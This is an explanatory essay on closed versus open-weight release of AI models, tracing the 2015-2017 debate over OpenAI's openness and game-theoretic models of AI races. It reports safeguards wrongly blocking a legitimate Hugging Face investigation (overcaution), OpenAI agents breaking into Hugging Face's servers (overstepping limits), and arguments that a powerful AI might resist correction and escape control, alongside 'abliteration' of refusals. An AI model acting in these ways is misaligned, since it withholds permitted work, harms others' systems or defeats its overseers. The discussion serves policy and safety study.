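# Closed versus open release of AI models, and the argument that closed development is cooperative with safety

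## What a developer releases and what it keeps

The main product of training a large AI model is an enormous file of numbers, called weights. If the company publishes the file, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. If the company keeps the file on its own computers and sells access over the internet, the model is closed. Researchers and companies have argued since 2015 over which practice is safer. Some of them hold that keeping a model closed is cooperative, because it denies a dangerous tool to people who would misuse it and spares careful developers from having to hurry.

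### What the weights allow

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training adjusts these billions or even trillions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, and their final values contain whatever the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, stresses how much computing and other resources it takes to find those values. Somebody who copies the file gets them without using those resources.

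A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API) and gets replies back, but never receives the model file. Because every request passes through its machines, the developer can log, filter or refuse requests, and can ban customers. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, banned accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It also reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

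A person who has a model's weights can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can trace which internal activity goes with which output. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples to change its behaviour. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that some developers offer fine-tuning through an API too. In that case, the work happens on the developer's machines, and the developer can refuse a job.

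Some people alter open models to remove whatever makes them refuse requests, which is called "abliteration". CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, brings up more than 8,000 models. Özcan and colleagues write that a user who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

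A user can have good reason to want a model whose use its developer does not restrict. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate using advanced closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models.

The last difference is that an open release is permanent. Once other people have copied the model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw them as it could a closed model, even if someone discovers a year later that the model is good at something very harmful.

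Anyone may download a model whose weights have been released, but running the largest ones requires owning or renting serious hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 5.6 terabytes. Rough compression to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far too much for one machine with consumer graphics cards, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The hardware requirement excludes most hobbyists, but not a company, a government or a criminal group with a budget.

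A rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. It does this by sending the model a large number of requests and training a new model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Many observers believe Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, though several of those developers deny it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic described new defences against distillation in October 2026.

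### The steps between secret and public

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, divided the range into six levels, from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems whose every component is public. The examples are now old, but the levels are still useful.

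At the secret end of the range, outsiders may not even know that a model exists. In a recent example, Moonshot, a developer with a reputation for openness, kept back one version of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cybersecurity data from the training of the version it published, to make the model less useful to attackers. That version solves 81% of the problems on one security test, against 90.5% for the unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

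The next option is to give access only to vetted users. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Attackers as well as defenders would want that list, which helps explain the restriction.

A developer can also offer a public API, which lets anyone who pays and follows the rules use the model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 this way. A chat website is a narrower version, since visitors can do little besides type and read. Such arrangements, vetted or public, are called structured access, a term coined by Shevlane. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this as offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its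 policies, monitor use and revoke access.

A developer that releases open weights gives up those powers. Moonshot sold API access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from late October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face about two weeks later, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). After such a release, the developer has only the licence to control how others use the model. Moonshot's lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but a business that sells it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with the company. Such a licence can restrain an established firm, but it is weak against other users. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it.

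The most open developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can study how the model was made and, in principle, rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models this way in November 2025. Few of the most capable models come with so much. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 with a detailed technical report and three of its training tools. That is generous by current standards, but Lv's list includes no training data. The headline still calls the model "open-source", a phrase that newspapers and companies use loosely. The accurate term for a model whose weights are public is "open-weight", whatever else its developer withholds.

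### Open about what?

A developer can release its models' weights, publish its research findings, and disclose what its models can do, how it tries to make them safe and what it ultimately aims to build. People who favour openness about one of these often oppose it about another, without contradicting themselves.

In *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Releasing strategic information helps the public monitor a developer and gives competitors little they can use to build their own systems. Krakovna suggested that a developer might also release only some of its technical information, publishing the code that specifies an advanced system's goals and withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. The philosopher Nick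 Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise judged each kind of openness separately.

In practice, a company may release some things and withhold others. In 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models but, as Özcan and colleagues complain, did not publish an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Anthropic keeps its weights private, yet the public knows about the attempted misuse of Claude for biological weapons. Which company is more open depends on whether one means weights or safety information.

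The case for closed development rests on two claims. The first is that a developer can notice and stop people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack only if it keeps the model's weights private. The second is that a leading developer has time to work on safety if its work is not available to everyone, whereas if all developers start from the same point, any that pauses is overtaken and the race becomes reckless. Either claim could be true without the other. Even perfect monitoring of customers would not slow competitors, and a company that kept its weights private but published its training methods in full would help prevent misuse but do very little to preserve its lead.

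### What "cooperative" means

The argument about closed development uses "cooperative" in a sense from game theory, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "considerate". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, describes a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not doing so. In the paper's usage, an AI developer "cooperates" when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, which includes being willing to delay a release, and "defects" when it lets that level drop to get ahead.

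Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Each can hold the weights back, or release them immediately and win users from the other. The first number in each cell of the table is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
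| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both would rather be in the top left cell than the bottom right. But if A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and releasing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Releasing is worth one point more whatever *p* is, so A releases even if it trusts B completely. B reasons the same way, so both release and get 1 each.

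Changing the payoffs can make holding back the better choice. If a fine or customers' distrust takes two points from a developer that releases alone, the 4s in the table become 2s. Releasing is then worth *p* + 1 to A, and holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so A's choice now depends on how much it trusts the other developer. Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation more likely. One is a higher *p*. The other four change the payoffs: a larger reward when both cooperate, a smaller loss for the one who cooperates alone, a smaller gain for the one who defects alone, and a worse result when both defect.

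Closure is cooperative in this sense only if the table describes the real situation, and it may not. The table assumes that a developer gives something up by keeping its weights private. A company that makes its money by selling API access may find that closure is more profitable whatever its rivals do, and in that case it has no temptation to resist. That does not make closure harmful, but it does make it poor evidence that the company is acting in the public interest.

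The table also leaves out everyone except the developers. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a collective action problem, which companies would like to solve and customers would prefer they didn't. If A and B both kept their models closed mainly to charge more, they could each score 3 while the public was worse off. Closed development is therefore good cooperation only if the harm it prevents is real and would affect more people than the shareholders.

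### The position in December 2026

The strongest models are closed. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. Hugging Face, which hosts them, estimates that the best open models are two to five months behind closed ones of similar performance, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Other estimates run to nine months. The gap also depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks for AI agents, but scored 37% on a set of hard academic questions, where the leader scored 68%.

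## 2015 to 2017: the first case for closed development

OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. In its launch post, it encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and said it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) contrasted OpenAI with company laboratories, which also published papers but let commercial interests guide their research. In those years, "open" meant open research, and people argued about algorithms and code but rarely about trained weights.

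Two of the founders, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, went further than the post in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes at length. They wanted many AIs rather than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's software to surpass human intelligence, and said everyone would be able to use it. Levy asked whether that would empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain those who aren't, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in much the same way. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nobody would be able to stop it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

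The founders had Google in mind. A later lawsuit between Musk and Altman made many of their messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that many people thought led the field. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

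In private the founders also planned for exceptions. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which not to. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Three weeks later, in the interview, he told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The launch post was more careful, encouraging researchers to publish without promising to publish everything.

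### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

*Should AI Be Open?* appeared six days after OpenAI's launch, and most later writers on the question answered it or built on it. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, thought the founders' fear of a malicious user, "Dr. Evil", was misplaced, because Dr. Evil could do harm with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) only if he could control it. Alexander doubted that anybody would manage to control the first one, and joked that people should weep with joy if Dr. Evil did.

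Alexander proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test a system for as long as it takes to be confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. The argument against openness then runs roughly as follows:

1. Careless developers are faster. Testing takes years, and Dr. Amoral skips it, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
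2. Careful developers can therefore win only if they have a lead. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see what was at stake and all join Dr. Good.
3. Publishing gives the lead away. If Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence, posts the plans and then pauses to test, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches the thing on.
4. Control is hard. A powerful AI may end up with a goal its makers never intended, and may resist their attempts to change it.
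5. Takeoff may be sudden. An AI could go from the level of a cow to far beyond the human level in weeks, which Alexander, following Bostrom, called a "hard takeoff".

If all five hold, a policy of full openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI development goes.

Alexander supported the fourth premise with the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally told someone to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers and daily use by tens of millions of people. Google could patch such a mistake, but a system smarter than its makers might not let them fix it. Alexander supported the fifth premise with evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If most of that last step came from bigger brains, programmers who had built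 a cow-level AI might need to do little more than add simulated neurons.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Alexander conceded that if AI improved slowly, the world would probably contain many AIs of similar ability, people could adjust them until they cooperated, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. Dr. Amoral's faulty system would still do damage, but other people would see it, have comparable systems of their own and get another try. AI that is hard to control is dangerous whether it improves slowly or suddenly, but only a sudden takeoff would leave no chance to correct the first mistake.

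It is also the premise with the weakest support. The comparison between species is a reason to think that a small increase in intelligence can have enormous effects, but it is little evidence of how long engineers need to produce that increase, which determines how much time Dr. Good and the rest of the world have to react.

Alexander then asked what benefit could justify the risk, and considered the dangers that the founders might have had in mind. One company might dominate AI, as Microsoft had once dominated personal computing, but competitors had caught up with Microsoft. The rich might get better AI than the poor, but Alexander thought this mattered far less than human extinction. He took more seriously the worry that somebody would use AI to become more powerful than a government. If such a person gained power gradually, Alexander argued, the government would notice and step in. If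 they gained it too quickly for the government to react, then takeoff was sudden after all, and giving everyone the research would be the worst thing to do.

The dilemma depends on a government that is able to notice and willing to act, and on how bad one thinks a permanent private dictatorship would be. Alexander was fairly relaxed about Google's Larry Page ruling the world with a superintelligent adviser. He preferred constitutional government but did not put its loss on the same scale as extinction. Musk and Altman evidently feared a private dictatorship more than he did.

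Near the end of the essay, Alexander wrote that people in the field had described an intensifying competition in which no team could both stay careful and keep pace. Alexander had hoped that everyone involved would be "good cooperators" but concluded that they weren't. Alexander suggested that OpenAI might even be an act of desperation by a Dr. Good, who was giving research away to win the help of academics and volunteers because there was no other way to keep up. Askell and colleagues later analysed this collective action problem, in which holding back is the cooperative move.

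In 2017 the essayist Ben Hoffman applied the argument to DeepMind, the leader at the time. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman wrote that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead, which would have given it time to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. He argued that OpenAI made that lead less secure by becoming a credible rival, and that its publications made it easier for more rivals to appear, some of them less interested in safety. Hoffman was especially unhappy that the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder worried about AI risk, had just awarded OpenAI the largest grant it had ever made to get a seat on the board.

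Only half of this argument is an objection to openness, because a secretive OpenAI would have ended DeepMind's comfortable lead just as surely. Hoffman also thought it more likely than not that neither laboratory's work had much to do with superintelligence, in which case publishing it benefited the world and the harm came from drawing money and attention away from safety research.

### The emails of January 2016

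Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders in an email sent to Musk on 2 January 2016. The sender's name is blacked out in the published archive, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives it as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, OpenAI's main competitor. The sender was responding to Musk's interviews about open-sourcing AI, and said that openness would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

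Hassabis had a stake in the answer. An open competitor would erode DeepMind's lead, and DeepMind was already competing with OpenAI for staff. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counter-offers to everyone OpenAI had hired. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman and to two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, one of the field's leading researchers, answered within the hour. He agreed with Alexander that if takeoff was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. He wrote that it would therefore make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant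 that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The salaries help explain the remark about recruitment. In February 2016 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was offering new researchers $175,000 a year and a bonus of $125,000. One person it wanted to hire was making $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock, and one who had already joined had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. OpenAI needed to offer something besides money. Bostrom noted the same year that researchers like to work where they can publish, because publishing builds their reputation, and that this gives a laboratory a self-interested reason to be open. OpenAI's publications are therefore weak evidence of its good faith,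 just as private weights are weak evidence of good faith in a company that sells API access.

The founders partly disclosed the qualification in March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer that Musk approved, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. OpenAI (2024) published the January exchange eight years later, in response to Musk's lawsuit.

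Neither message includes a way to tell when to close development. Sutskever's test was getting closer to building AI, and the people who would judge how close they were also had to staff the laboratory and, later, fund it.

### Bostrom and the ability to pause

Bostrom's paper is the most careful treatment from this period. It came out as a technical report in 2016 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, unless he specifies otherwise.

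Bostrom thought open publication was good in the short term. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so publication spreads the benefits at almost no cost. Over a few years, the effect is less clear. A law or custom that forced every developer to publish might reduce the profits that pay for research. A single laboratory that chose to publish would have little or no such effect on the others' incentives, and would probably speed up progress a little. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm at that stage.

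The paper sets out two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever has such an AI uses it for the common good. Bostrom thought openness would affect both mainly by making the race to develop AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front.

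In Bostrom's example, part of the safety work can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished, and it takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop, do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose its place, perhaps to a developer that won't do the work at all. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can run the safe one and stay ahead. Having more competitors makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder to get all of them to agree not to.

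Bostrom's argument needs weaker assumptions than Alexander's. It assumes only that safety work takes time and that being first brings lasting influence, not that AI will leap from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month. But it is incomplete, because a lead only gives a developer the option of pausing, and in 2016 Bostrom had no evidence on whether developers would use a lead for safety.

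#### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Bostrom also questioned Altman's answer to Levy, that many AIs would restrain the dangerous ones. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in humans' interests. Competition among many *Homo sapiens* didn't protect the other human species. If developers all start from the same published code, their AIs may well share the same flaw and fail together. Even a balance of power that protected people for a while might not last.

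Another difficulty is that Altman's reply works only where defenders can stop an attack at reasonable cost. If advances in biotechnology made it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism and very expensive to protect against one, a single malicious person could do the damage even if most people were good. The more people had the tools, the more likely it would be that one of them was malicious. Defenders may be able to stop some harmful uses of AI at reasonable cost and not others, so a general appeal to the goodness of most people can't settle the matter.

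#### Ideas or computers

Bostrom accepted part of Musk and Altman's case, agreeing that openness makes the race closer and so makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But who gains depends on what is scarce, which he illustrated with a small model.

Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A researcher who works alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share everything among themselves finds a given idea in that time with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all *k* with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, and its advantage grows with the number of ideas needed.

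For illustration, suppose *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members. Then *p* is about 0.095 and *q* is about 0.63. The table gives the chance of success when three ideas are needed, both if everyone must find all three and if other people have already published two of them.

| | All three ideas secret | Two already published |
|---|---|---|
| **Lone researcher** | 0.09% | 9.5% |
| **Group of ten** | 25% | 63% |

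Publication makes the group two and a half times as likely to succeed, and the lone researcher about a hundred times as likely. If a shortage of ideas limits AI development, openness gives a real chance to what Bostrom called a "guy in a garage". If a shortage of computing power limits it, a person in a garage can't succeed even with the published ideas, and success goes to whoever can afford the machines, mostly existing companies and governments. Bostrom said nobody yet knew which shortage it would be.

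#### What to be open about

The paper strongly favors some kinds of openness. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided that a developer didn't reveal too much else in the process. A careless developer who adopts a shared safety technique becomes less dangerous without getting any closer to winning. Outsiders are also particularly useful for safety. Developers find out quickly when their AI doesn't work, but they can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe, so they need critics who don't share their hopes for it. Outsiders may also be more willing than a company's own staff to work on something that benefits everybody.

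Openness about goals and governance also helps because a developer that publishes its aims can attract support if the aims are good. And if rivals believe they would share in the benefits of its success, they have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Bostrom suggested that developers could strengthen this belief by owning stock in one another, running joint projects or promising to collaborate. His view of openness about capabilities was more mixed, because it helps governments prepare but may also intensify the race.

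Bostrom considered the plan that Sutskever had described in private. A laboratory could publish freely while advanced AI was far off, since anything it released then would spread before the critical period anyway, and close later. That would bring most of the short-term benefits of openness and avoid most of the long-term drawbacks. But a laboratory that can stop sharing at will has made no credible commitment to share. The founders had presented openness as protection against a monopoly, and Sutskever's plan gave up that protection by keeping the option to close. Bostrom added that it may be easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, in which case starting open would reduce a laboratory's later options.

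The overall judgment also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the human population dies each year. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, and who expects superintelligence to greatly extend lives, has reason to accept more risk to get it sooner. Bostrom's case against publishing late-stage research is strongest for people who give future generations equal weight, because future generations would lose far more from extinction than from a delay.

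### Openness as the cooperative act

An opposing view, also based on cooperation, held that well-meaning developers need to find one another and join forces so that they reach advanced AI before anyone malicious does. On this view, sharing is a credible signal of good faith, because any group can say that it means well but selfish groups will be reluctant to give away valuable work. Developers who share can recognise and help one another, while a secretive developer looks selfish and gets no help. Malicious people will copy whatever is public, but that matters less than the strength of the network opposing them. Publishing gives an advantage to malicious developers who keep their own work secret, but if nobody publishes, well-meaning developers lose the benefit of working together.

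In the game-theoretic sense, this is as much cooperation as holding back is. The two camps disagree about what developers should cooperate to achieve. One wants the trustworthy groups to move faster than everyone else, and the other wants everyone to have time.

The signalling argument has two weak points. First, sharing is a meaningful signal only while it requires a sacrifice, and it also helped OpenAI attract staff. Second, a malicious group can read everything the network publishes without contributing anything, so the network stays ahead only through what outsiders can't get from its publications. That may be quite a lot. Krakovna pointed out in 2016 that researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from a paper because the paper doesn't convey all the tuning that made the system work. Krakovna thought it much safer to publish papers and data than to release all the code needed to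 run a human-level AI. But if the network's advantage lies in unpublished know-how, it depends on a kind of closure, and its members could get much of the benefit by sharing privately with one another.

The computer scientist Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asking how anyone could know that Dr. Good really was good. Trade secrecy had let Volkswagen mislead the public about what the emissions software in its cars did. Hibbard expected something worse from AI. Companies paid by advertisers and political clients would build systems that slipped persuasion into ordinary conversation, until they could steer whole societies. He thought people could resist if they knew what the systems were for. Alexander had trusted governments to pass regulations, but Hibbard thought AI was so complicated that companies could easily shape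 the rules to their own advantage (regulatory capture) unless an informed public was watching.

Hibbard denied that a download would be enough for Dr. Amoral, because the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. A project of that size would be hard to hide, and governments could stop it if public opinion demanded it. Hibbard also expected a slower takeoff than Alexander did. Whoever won the race would already be using their computers efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump, and an AI would have to gather much of its knowledge by interacting with the world, which takes time.

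Hibbard's question about Dr. Good is the best objection to Alexander's second premise, which assumes that the leading developer is the careful one. But the remedy may not have to be open source. An inspector with access to Volkswagen's software could have exposed the deception without publishing any code, and Bostrom, who worried about releasing code, also wanted outsiders to supervise a project's plans and goals. Hibbard went further because he thought inspectors answer to governments, which companies can influence more easily than they can influence an angry public.

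Krakovna reported that the AI safety community was itself divided, and looked for a compromise. Krakovna noted that both openness and secrecy are difficult to enforce because outsiders can't easily check how much of its research a company is sharing, and proposed that the leading companies write joint guidelines on what to publish.

### Algorithms that could leak

In August 2026 Alexander explained why the early critics had objected to OpenAI's plan, in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. They didn't yet know about computing power, training or scaling (making models better by making them bigger). They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anybody who had the algorithm could then run a leading laboratory. As things turned out, Alexander wrote, people who download an open-weight model can use it but can't improve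 on it.

In the 2015 essay, Alexander foresaw that progress might come from size, but he imagined a programmer typing a larger number into the code and left out the data centre needed to run it. Researchers at OpenAI made a similar mistake. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that progress in AI depended on key ideas from top people, and that big clusters of computers were well worth having but less important. By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised only in early 2017 that they would need vast computing power, costing billions of dollars a year.

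Not everyone made this mistake. Hibbard had said in March 2016 that only a few institutions would have enough computing power, and Bostrom had considered both possibilities. Even Sutskever, replying to Hassabis's email, described an unscrupulous builder with an overwhelming amount of hardware, which Alexander's Dr. Amoral hardly seemed to need.

Alexander's third premise holds in a narrower form after this correction. A laboratory that publishes its methods gives some of its lead to every company and government that can afford to use them, though not to the most careless person in the world. Bostrom's worry about pausing still applies to those rivals, but they are few enough that they might conceivably reach an agreement, which everyone with an internet connection could never have done.

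The footnote is right that downloaders can't train the next generation at home, but it slightly overstates how little they can do, since people do alter open models by fine-tuning them. The cost of training also creates a danger that the early critics paid little attention to, because a downloader doesn't have to pay it and needs far less hardware to run the model than its developer needed to train it. Dr. Evil, whom Alexander had dismissed in 2015, needs only a model that is good at hacking or biology and follows instructions, not a superintelligence. By 2026 Alexander was more troubled by that kind of misuse than by the possibility of an open-weight model taking over.

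## Whether secrecy slows a race: what the models say

Bostrom had earlier helped write a mathematical version of his point that a lead gives a developer time to pause. Economists and game theorists have since built other models of AI races, and in some of them sharing slows the race. The models are simple enough to work through with small numbers, which makes it easier to see what each conclusion depends on.

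### A lead that pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability level, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

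A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, the leader's equilibrium safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e* or zero, respectively. The paper justifies this formula in only a sentence or two, but it is easy to check. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* is more than Δ/*e*. So Δ/*e* is the highest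 safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

The table shows what happens if the leader publishes work that halves its lead. The numbers are illustrative. A lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before sharing** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
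| **Sharing halves the lead** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| **Sharing also halves enmity** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| **Sharing cuts enmity to a quarter** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The second row is the case for secrecy. The last two rows matter because Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, along with merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Only the ratio of lead to enmity counts, so sharing makes the race safer if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Nobody has measured how much goodwill a release creates. A leader whose lead is much larger than the enmity already takes full precautions and can give up some of that lead at no risk.

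*The IAEA Solution*, a later model of rivalry between states, describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and, in return, the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but it depends on the leader having something that the laggard can't download.

### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and when each team knows only its own. The next table uses the paper's formulas for two teams, with a highest possible capability of 2 in the first row and 1 in the second.

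| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Teams that know they are weak take risks to make up for it, and teams that know they are nearly level with their rivals take risks to get ahead. The paper calls this "the curse of too much information". The second row is a partial exception. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

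This finding is about developers knowing how capable their rivals are. A developer can reveal its model's capability by publishing test scores, without giving away any of its lead, whereas publishing the weights also gives rivals the model.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model, a better score improves a team's odds by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is extremely high, their results reduce to the formula Δ/*e*. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads usually settle the race. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6, where a team that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time.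 If luck matters more than that, a team gains little by cutting corners, and public knowledge helps because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

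In an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a bigger lead reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and fears losing may deploy a technology before it knows how to make it safe.

Secrecy about capabilities causes a different problem when developers want to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed pace. In the model, there is no risk as long as neither firm gets ahead of the safety research. Each firm may be willing to keep to that pace if it can see the other doing so, and if each would race as soon as it caught the other cheating.

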